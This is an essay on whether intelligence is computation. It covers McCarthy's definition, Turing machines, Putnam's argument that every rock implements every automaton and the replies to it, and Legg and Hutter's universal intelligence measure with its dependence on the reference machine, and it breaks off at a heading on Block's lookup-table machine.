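# Is intelligence computation? The claim, the evidence for it and the objections

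## What the claim says and what counts as computation

According to the computational view of intelligence, to be intelligent is to compute well enough to succeed in one's surroundings. On this view, a chess master, a crow that works out how to get food from a tube and a program that plans delivery routes differ from a stone, and from one another, in the computations they can carry out and in what those computations achieve. The idea goes back to the seventeenth century, and since the 1950s it has guided much work in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. Critics have argued that mathematical insight exceeds what any program can do, that everyday skill can't be reduced to rules, and that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding them. How strong these objections are depends on which claim they are directed at and on what computation is.

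In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". McCarthy was one of the four researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name.

McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes the things other than thought that help people achieve goals, such as muscle, money and luck. If two generals have the same plan, the one with more soldiers wins more battles, but nobody credits him with the better mind. The line is not always clear. A carpenter's skill is partly in his hands, and it takes some argument to say how much of a practised grip is computation and how much is anatomy.

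An "ability" covers what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, as well as what it has already done. A mathematician therefore still has mathematical ability while asleep, and one lucky guess is not enough to show ability. This point also bears on whether a rock computes, which is discussed below.

Goals are harder to define. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), asked in a 2016 essay whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. His answer, summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A goal in this sense is an outcome that a system tends to bring about, or that an observer ascribes to it to predict its behaviour. The thermostat then has a goal and a very modest ability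 to achieve it. This fits McCarthy's view that intelligence comes in varying kinds and degrees, in people, many animals and some machines. A drawback is that whether something is intelligent may depend partly on the observer.

"In the world" means that a system is judged by its success in an environment outside itself. An environment is anything an agent receives observations from and acts on, such as a forest, a chessboard or a stock exchange. Later formal definitions measure that success numerically.

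McCarthy considered his definition incomplete. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should count as intelligent. His definition therefore treats intelligence as a kind of computation but does not specify which kind. He thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood well enough to program, so he refused to treat "Is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question.

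Thomas Hobbes described reasoning in *Leviathan* (1651) as "nothing but reckoning", as *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) recalls, and in 1694 Gottfried Leibniz designed a cranked machine that could do all four operations of arithmetic. Neither had a general account of what reckoning is or how far it reaches. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936, and in 1950 he proposed testing whether a machine conversing by teletype could convince a knowledgeable judge that it was human. McCarthy thought that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it didn't know enough about people. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped write an early program that proved theorems of logic, made a bolder proposal, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a physical system's capacity to store symbols and manipulate them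 by rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. McCarthy's wording is looser, since it requires computation but leaves open whether that involves symbols.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Computation here means transforming inputs and internal states into outputs by a rule that can be stated without mentioning the material that carries it out. For example, a rule for telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s needs two internal states, EVEN and ODD. A system following the rule starts in EVEN, switches state at each 1, stays in the same state at each 0, and reports its state at the end. On the input 1011, it goes through the states EVEN, ODD, ODD, EVEN, ODD and correctly reports ODD.

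A carpenter could build this from a chute and a wooden rocker that tips to its other side whenever a marble drops on it. A marble stands for 1, and a beat without a marble stands for 0. An electrical engineer could build it from a small circuit whose output switches between low and high voltage at every pulse. Marbles and pulses have almost nothing in common physically, but anyone who knows the rule can predict what both devices will do.

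A rule of this kind is an algorithm, a finite set of exact steps that a machine can follow without further judgement. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) requires the instructions to be finite in number and to use a finite alphabet. Whatever executes them must be able to carry out each one in a finite time and then "know" what to do next (the quotation marks are Rapaport's). The procedure must stop with its goal accomplished.

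Turing showed that computation takes little machinery. A Turing machine reads and writes discrete symbols on a tape, following a finite list of instructions. Other logicians of the 1930s, including Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel, proposed quite different definitions of what an algorithm can compute, and all of the definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This agreement is a large part of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* adds that nobody has found a counterexample, and that a Turing machine seems able to reproduce every operation a person performs while following an exact procedure.

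Turing also proved that some of his machines are universal. A universal machine takes an encoded description of any other machine as part of its input and then does what that machine would have done. This is why one laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program without being rewired, within the limits of its time and memory. Even a universal machine cannot compute most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Each Turing machine is a finite table of instructions, so all the machines can be put in a single infinite list, but no such list can contain all the functions.

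The thesis is about algorithms. It does not imply that every physical process is a computation, or that the brain must be a computer because it is physical. One of the stronger, physical versions of the thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. Taken strictly, that is probably too strong. If radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of the clicks from a radioactive sample will, with probability one, not match the output of any Turing machine. A weaker version covers only processes that someone could use to obtain the values of a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are good reasons to believe this version, since every computing mechanism built so far computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute.

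McCarthy regarded this theory as relevant to artificial intelligence but not as an answer to its fundamental problems. His view makes sense because computability theory identifies what programs can and cannot do, but does not distinguish a program that reasons from one that sorts addresses.

### Identity, explanation and simulation

People who say that intelligence is computation may mean any of three things. The *identity claim* is that intelligence is nothing more than computational ability that succeeds in an environment. The *explanatory claim* is that the best explanation of intelligent behaviour is the computation that produces it. The *simulation claim* is that some computer program could reproduce everything that intelligence does. McCarthy's definition is a version of the identity claim. The Dartmouth proposal, which he co-wrote in 1955, rested instead on the conjecture that every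 feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

An argument for one of these claims need not support the others. Programs simulate hurricanes, but few meteorologists think a hurricane itself computes anything. Likewise, a perfect simulation of intelligence would not settle whether brains compute. A program could even reproduce a person's behaviour by looking up each response in a table. A human life is finite, so if we record its inputs and outputs to finite precision and ignore chance, a finite table could pair every possible history of inputs with the person's response. Nobody could compile such a table, but its possibility in principle is enough to establish a version of the simulation claim, and it explains nothing about how people think.

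The explanatory claim does not imply the identity claim either. Someone might accept that computation best explains how a person gets the right answers but still hold that intelligence requires more, such as understanding what the answers mean (the issue in John Searle's Chinese room argument). The identity claim also does not imply that a digital program could reproduce intelligence exactly. If the brain computes with continuously varying quantities, it is an analogue computer, and a digital program might only approximate it.

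Fitz similarly distinguishes strong computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, the view that any adequate scientific theory of cognition must be computational. One argument for the weak view is that a computer can express any rule-governed process and cognition transforms representations according to rules, so a computational model of cognition is always available. This seems to show only that cognition can be simulated. Planets also follow rules that a computer can model, but gravitation explains their orbits, not any calculation by the planets. Fitz also appeals to the success of computational models in cognitive science, which bears more directly on explanation.

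Rapaport defends a simulation claim. He asks whether cognition is computable (he prefers the word to "intelligence", which suggests a high IQ), and he counts an aspect of cognition as computable if someone can construct a program whose input-output behaviour matches a human being's. He reasons that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that cognition isn't computable. Logicians have such a proof for other problems, such as deciding for every program and every input whether the program will eventually stop, but no comparable argument about cognition has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that artificial intelligence will fail, and also that intelligence is probably computable. Only the first conclusion follows from his argument. The lack of an accepted disproof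 doesn't make the claim probable, so the second conclusion needs other support, most obviously from what programs can already do.

He then goes beyond simulation and argues that anything that implements cognitive algorithms is itself cognitive. A computer that runs an algorithm for arithmetic really does arithmetic, and one that composes in the style of Bach really writes music, whether or not the music is any good. A simulated hurricane, by contrast, doesn't make anything wet. Much of the dispute over the identity claim is about whether simulated intelligence is more like the arithmetic or the hurricane. McCarthy's definition supports the comparison with arithmetic. If intelligence is part of an ability to achieve goals, then a program that achieves them by computing has that ability, not just a simulation of it. A critic who disagrees has to name something else that the program lacks.

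Consciousness is a separate subject from intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) describes a minimal program that solves calculus problems by symbolic manipulation or numerical methods. The program probably outperforms most people in that narrow domain, and it has some intelligence by both McCarthy's standard and Ng's, but few people would call it conscious. An argument that no program could feel pain therefore does not, by itself, show that no program could be intelligent. The example leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, and whether an intelligence as broad as a human being's would bring consciousness with it.

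### The triviality objection

If rocks turned out to run programs, the simulation claim could still be true, but the identity and explanatory claims would fail because they need computation to distinguish one system from another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam came to think that computation does not distinguish systems in this way.

In the 1960s Putnam proposed a permissive account of computation, now usually called the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the states of the computation so that the physical changes mirror the computational steps. Such pairings are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as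 does a circuit that keeps inverting its own output.

Putnam turned this sort of example into a theorem in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states and a table that fixes which state follows which. The first case involves an automaton without inputs, which alternates between states A and B, and any rock from 12:00 to 12:07.

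- Cut the period into seven one-minute stretches. Gravity and radiation from outside are always changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice, and the stretches correspond to seven separate sets of physical states, s1 to s7.
- Let *a* be the condition of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let *b* be the condition of being in s2, s4 or s6.
- Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton goes through ABABABA.

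The construction does not depend on the rock or on the choice of automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every automaton of this kind. Searle similarly argued, though less formally, that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

If they are right, calling a brain computational says no more about it than calling a wall computational, and McCarthy's phrase "computational part" doesn't distinguish one part from another. Computer science would suffer too, since there would be no fact about which of two machines is more powerful. Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, but it is a more awkward one for anyone interested in intelligence. To implement such an automaton, a system must at least give the right outputs for its inputs, which rocks do not. But Putnam claimed that any system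 that does this implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. A machine that works out its answers and one that reads the same answers off a stored list would then be performing the same computations, and the explanatory claim would have no content.

### Replies from causal structure and from function

Chalmers replies that to implement an automaton, a system must do more than match its trace, the sequence of states it passes through on one occasion. If the system were in a given state, however it got there, it would have to pass into the right next state. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because if a cloud had crossed the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover. An automaton also usually has states that a particular run never visits, and Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to them. The wooden rocker shares much more than a trace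 with its automaton, because a different sequence of marbles would have sent it through the different sequence of states that the automaton specifies.

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument before rejecting it. If the rock has one part that runs reliably through a series of states, like a clock, and another that stays wherever it is set, like a dial, it implements every inputless automaton, including the automaton's hypothetical states. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata have little structure, since each follows a fixed sequence of states. Inputs introduce branching, but a similar construction works if the system also records every input it receives. A device that always prints zero, with a dial and such a record attached, would count as implementing a machine that tests numbers for primality and then prints zero whatever the result.

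Chalmers therefore switches to a combinatorial state automaton, whose internal state is a list of components. Each component corresponds to a separate region of the physical system and changes in a way that depends on the others. A contrived mapping would now require every part of the system to carry a record of every part. With only three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps. No realistic object can grow like that. Searle's wall lacks the required causal organisation, so it does not run WordStar under any interpretation.

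The monstrous cheating system is still logically possible. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count, but he leaves open what condition would exclude it. His demand for separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers with virtual memory move data from place to place. One object may also implement several automata at once. Chalmers treats this as harmless, like a computer running two programs, but Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different *complex* automata simultaneously. If having a mind were just a matter of implementing the right automaton, such a system might have several minds. The corresponding problem for intelligence is which of the computations explains a success.

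Another rejoinder concerns the appeal to counterfactuals. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats from Putnam's theorem to the weaker result that, over a finite stretch of time, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Someone who thinks that a person's present experience depends only on what is actually happening in the brain may find this troubling, because the rock's trace would then count as much as the brain's. The result is a much weaker objection to a computational account of intelligence, because an ability consists in what a system would do in other circumstances, and a theory of intelligence has to take those circumstances into account.

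Even under the counterfactual test, every deterministic physical system computes some function, as Campbell and Yang observe in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* Chalmers accepts that everything computes something. Defenders of this position reply that the word "computational" was never meant to provide the explanation, and that a rock and a laptop differ in *which* computations they perform. That seems enough to keep the explanatory claim from being empty, though it makes "the brain computes" a much less interesting claim than its proponents hoped.

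Gualtiero Piccinini thinks this concession is too large. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he argues that mapping accounts still imply that everything computes, even with counterfactual or causal conditions added. He starts instead from functional mechanisms, which are systems of organised components that have functions, such as the digestive system. A computing system is a functional mechanism whose function is to process something according to a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences in it, so another material with the same differences would work as well. A rock does not compute, because its parts have no functions. A stomach does not compute either, because its parts' functions depend on the chemistry of food, and voltages could not replace the food.

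This account also allows for error. Suppose a splinter jams the wooden rocker on the last marble of 1011, so that it wrongly shows "even". On Piccinini's account the rocker has miscomputed the function it was built for, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. This is an advantage of Piccinini's account, since people judge intelligence partly by its mistakes. In 2024 Piccinini and Neal Anderson also proposed a restriction on mappings, which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature indicates how far the sequence has run, which a bare 0 or 1 does not.

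The mechanistic account depends on functions. A rocker has a function because a carpenter gave it one, but nobody designed the brain, so the account needs biological functions to be matters of fact. If they were only a way of looking at organisms, Searle's objection about the wall would apply again. The account also requires that a computing process not depend on the particular material that carries it out, and whether neural processes meet this requirement is a question for neuroscience. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, an article in the journal *Ergo*, rejects the account outright. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir grants that many of his colleagues accept the mechanistic account, but he defends a rival on which laptops and nervous systems compute because their states have meaning, unlike those of stomachs, hurricanes and rocks.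 Both accounts rightly count a pocket calculator as a computing system, so what would make a computing system intelligent has to come from the other half of McCarthy's definition, the achievement of goals.

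## Success in an environment as a measure of intelligence

Some definitions measure intelligence by what a system achieves, regardless of what happens inside it. McCarthy's definition only partly fits this description, because it requires both success and that computation be the cause of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who worked together at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, started from other people's definitions and tried to express success as a single number.

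### What some 70 definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Among the psychologists, Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems, and E. G. Boring said it was what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter found three features that kept coming up: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

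Many of the definitions list mental capacities instead. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, respond that intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. They are more critical of V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which seems to imply that a library is intelligent. They count knowledge towards intelligence only if the agent can use it for some purpose.

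The experts agree less than this suggests. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter derive their definition from ten others that they picked for their similar perspective, and they interpret further definitions to fit only afterwards. Their definition also has nothing that corresponds to McCarthy's "computational part", although they see clear connections between his definition and theirs. An agent that achieves its goals by being rich or strong would therefore seem to satisfy it.

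### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter put the sentence into mathematics by describing an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. They use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a rat or a simple program, but a trainer can teach a dog a trick by feeding it at the right moments.

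One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the player does best by guessing one head every time, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

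Success also depends on when someone measures it. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer is ahead, by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid having to choose a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards. The measure is

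Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

and its symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
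- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal machine, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward stays within the limit.
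- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern something has. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For most random-looking strings of that length, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

The weights have to be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and an infinite sum of equal weights has no finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as the first four terms, but it gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, and an agent that expects simple patterns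 will also do well on Υ because simple environments count for more.

An environment's complexity determines its weight, and complexity is different from difficulty. A complex environment, full of intricate detail, may still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

The measure ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It generally does better than the random agent, but it fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it keeps no record of its own last move. A learner with a longer memory succeeds there. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward now and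 climbing earns a much larger one a turn later. The learner with a longer memory usually rests, while one that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores below even the basic learner, because chess is one complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue can't exploit simple regularities in any other environment.

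### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum works. The complexities are far smaller than any realistic environment would have.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

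The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. By this measure the specialist is slightly more intelligent, even though it earns nothing in two of the three environments. To score higher than the specialist, the generalist would have to earn more than about 0.615 in each environment.

Now suppose we measure complexity on another reference machine, on which A takes 3 bits and B takes 2. The agents are unchanged, but the specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at about 0.244, so the ranking reverses.

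Any two reference machines can simulate each other with a translating program, so their complexities for any object differ by at most a fixed number of bits. For many purposes, a difference of a few hundred bits doesn't matter when the shortest description of something is a million bits long. But in Υ, a one-bit difference in complexity doubles or halves an environment's weight, and in the example a single bit was enough to change which agent ranked first. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

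Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined. AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns every environment an initial probability based on the environment's complexity. It updates these probabilities as it receives observations, and it always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

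Leike and Hutter built a reference machine that gives a high prior probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An AIXI agent with this prior follows the routine unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it could find out only by departing from the routine. The routine can be any policy that a program can carry out. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this supposedly ideal agent does worse than guessing by coin toss.

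An AIXI built on a different reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Υ when scored on the original one. Leike and Hutter also kept the agent fixed and changed the reference machine behind the measure. Any AIXI scores almost 0 on some reference machine where other agents score almost 1, and any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

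Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a definition of "natural", which is hard to give. One could require that a machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but that leaves the choice of standard open and may not exclude much. If the threat only has to hold when the routine's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, programs for the ordinary machine need at most ten extra bits to run on the rigged one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily each universal machine can simulate the others, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

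AIXI does better when it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a time as if it were true. Such an agent will sometimes leave the routine and discover that nothing terrible happens. This fixes the agent, but any agent's score still depends on the weights.

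Ranking agents by success requires someone to decide which environments matter and how much weight to give each. The alternative is to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Even a stone does well in an environment that rewards keeping still. McCarthy's phrase "in the world" suggests considering only the sorts of environment that actually occur, which is a more modest choice than Legg and Hutter's. Once people agree on such a range, it is a matter of fact which agent does better in it, though the agreement itself doesn't come from mathematics.

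Another limitation of Υ is that no program can compute it, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary object. Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a fault in a definition. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern although no finite set of tests can rule out every pattern. In practice, one could test an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable variant that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a variant for letter sequences. On its scale, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable, but it involves only prediction and no action.

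### Luck and money

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a less intelligent player can do better than a more intelligent one. A questioner lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, she gets the note, and if she says no, the questioner keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time. But the questioner will shoot her if she says yes to the thirteenth, and she doesn't know this. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

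The dim player achieves more in this one environment, so his V is higher there. Υ corrects for this by including other environments. A game in which "yes" is always rewarded has a shorter description than one with an exception at the thirteenth note, so it has a larger weight, and the sensible player wins it. Luck with dice or cards needs no such correction, because V is already an average over chance. A gambler who puts his savings on one number at roulette and wins still has a policy with a negative expected return. Experiments would be needed to find out how ordinary people judge lucky successes.

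Money is a bigger problem for this measure. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, describes a hypothetical case in which Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve many more goals in many more environments, but hardly anyone would say he had become more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains by the resources it uses, and calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization".

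Dividing achievement by spending corrects for the gift only if achievement rises in proportion to spending, which it rarely does. Suppose a woman can solve 40 of 100 practical problems with a budget of 1,000 dollars, and 60 of them with 10,000 dollars. Her score per thousand dollars drops from 40 to 6, although her mind hasn't changed. A thermostat, which uses almost nothing, might score very well. Legg and Hutter object to a related idea, that intelligence should take account of limits on computing resources. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human being, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate. Other researchers include scarcity in the definition. Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*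 (2020) comments that his definition should give slightly more room to success at tasks, as we do when we call animals or human experts intelligent.

It seems better to hold resources fixed than to divide by them. Υ in effect holds money fixed. If we treat a bank balance as part of the environment, Gates's gift moves the recipient to an easier environment but doesn't change π, the rule by which he acts. His score stays the same because Υ already covers both rich and poor environments.

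McCarthy's "computational part" requires something similar, but the word "part" is a little misleading, because we can't always separate the contribution of thought to a person's success from those of money, muscle and luck. These factors often multiply one another. An investor who earns 10 percent on 1,000 dollars makes 100 dollars, but she needed both the capital and the decisions to make anything, so we can't say how many of the 100 dollars came from her thinking. We can say that she did better than someone who earned 5 percent on the same sum. Even this kind of comparison may depend on the level at which we hold the other factors fixed, since one general may be better with 500 guerrillas and another with 100,000 conscripts. McCarthy's definition therefore allows comparisons under stated conditions, but it may not give a single amount for the contribution of thought.

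The man with ten billion dollars can also buy computation by hiring analysts and renting a data centre. If his organisation then achieves more because it computes more, it has become more intelligent by McCarthy's definition. If we judge that the gift made nobody cleverer, we are thinking of the man without his staff.

### The paralysed body and the misplaced expert

Someone who is almost completely paralysed achieves little unaided, so by a crude measure of success she would count as unintelligent. Whether she does again depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. If her muscles are part of the agent, the agent has hardly any actions available and does badly in almost every environment. If the agent is only whatever selects the actions, her muscles belong to the environment, along with her wheelchair and her bank account. McCarthy's definition fits this second boundary better,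 because muscle is one of the things he wanted to exclude from intelligence.

Even a narrow channel of communication can be enough to show the difference. If a chess player can only blink, five yes-or-no blinks are enough to pick one of 32 legal moves. She can beat a healthy opponent this way, since physical strength doesn't help him at chess. If she can't even blink, she may still have the ability, as a sleeping mathematician does, but nobody could learn this from her behaviour. Legg and Hutter say that the intelligence of an agent without any goals would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The player's intelligence may be unobservable to someone without a brain scanner, but it does have practical consequence, because a new communication device might let her play again at once.

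*Playing Taboo* uses Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an example of an expert outside its usual environment. Watson would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake or expected it to find its own electricity. The chapter contrasts it with human beings, who can watch a bee build a hive and a beaver build a dam and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The lake is a poor test because Watson lacks arms and legs as well as the ability to adapt, and an intelligent person who was paralysed would also be helpless there. Legg and Hutter propose a fairer test, changing the rules of chess while keeping the board and the means of moving the same. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reprogrammed it.

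When the expert moves to a strange world, she loses the use of a skill. How quickly she learns new ones there counts to some extent towards Υ, because an agent that learns faster collects more reward. Her Υ doesn't fall when she moves, since it already covers every environment. McCarthy's definition is less clear. "The world" could mean any world she might find herself in, or only the one she lives in, in which case moving her would change her intelligence.

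Humans may themselves be specialists who would do poorly across the widest range of environments. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms over all computable environments. They had no experimental results to settle the question. If people did score badly, most readers would probably conclude that the range was too wide rather than that people lack intelligence.

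### What counts as a goal

In the formula, each environment supplies the rewards, so the agent's goal is already specified. Richard Sutton said in an interview on AIhub that a modern way to formulate a goal is in terms of reward, and that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is then intelligent almost by definition. Legg and Hutter admit, however, that the universe does not itself assign rewards to particular agents. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, arises inside the person, so reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. If the agent had complete control of that interpretation, it could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment.

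In his 2016 essay, Sutton followed Dennett in placing goals in the relation between a system and an observer. As Matuschak summarises it, a resident understands a thermostat best as something that tries to keep the house warm, whereas a technician repairing it does better to think about the mechanism. Sutton's 2020 paper, which mkschleg summarises in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, adds to McCarthy's definition that a goal-achieving system is one we understand more usefully in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms.

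An obvious objection is that this makes intelligence depend on the observer. The thermostat would have a little intelligence for the resident and none for the technician who had taken off its cover. Worse, a neuroscientist who could predict a chess player's every move from the state of her nerve cells might not need the idea that she was trying to win. For him, she would then have no goal and therefore no intelligence, even though she was playing as well as ever.

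The reply is that the facts that make a description useful don't depend on the observer's purposes, even though its usefulness does. The resident's predictions come true because the heating comes on when the room cools, whether or not anyone is watching. *Mind is About Information* (Sutton, 2001) suggests what the relevant facts are. It treats varying the means to achieve fixed ends as central to purpose, an idea taken from William James. James compared an air bubble with a frog. A bubble rising through water stops under an upturned jar and stays there, but a frog caught under the jar keeps trying different things until it gets round the rim.

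Anyone can run this test, including the technician. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the furnace on for longer and the room stays fairly warm. If someone disconnects the furnace, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. It is therefore closer to the bubble than to the frog, and Sutton's phrase "slightly mindlike" seems about right. The neuroscientist could run the test on the chess player too, and he would find that she had replies ready for moves her opponent never made. Observers can still differ over how much a system must vary its means before they say it has a goal. The boundary is vague, as it is for "tall", but the chess player still varies her means more than the thermostat does.

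An observer may also recognize that a system has a goal but be wrong about which one. Leike and Hutter point out that getting the lowest possible Υ is exactly as hard as getting the highest, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns the worst agent into the best. The agent with the lowest Υ is therefore extremely good at minimizing reward. Leaving aside whether an intelligent agent would choose better goals, we can't measure its success without knowing what it is trying to do. A father who deliberately loses to his small daughter at draughts, while keeping the game close, looks like a weak player to anyone who assumes that he wants to win. James's test would show that he is trying to lose, because whenever she made a mistake that would let him win, he would find a new way to lose.

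## Why success is not enough: stored answers, brute force and learning

A system can give a sensible answer every time without being intelligent, if somebody worked out all the answers beforehand and it only looks them up. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

### Block's conversation machine

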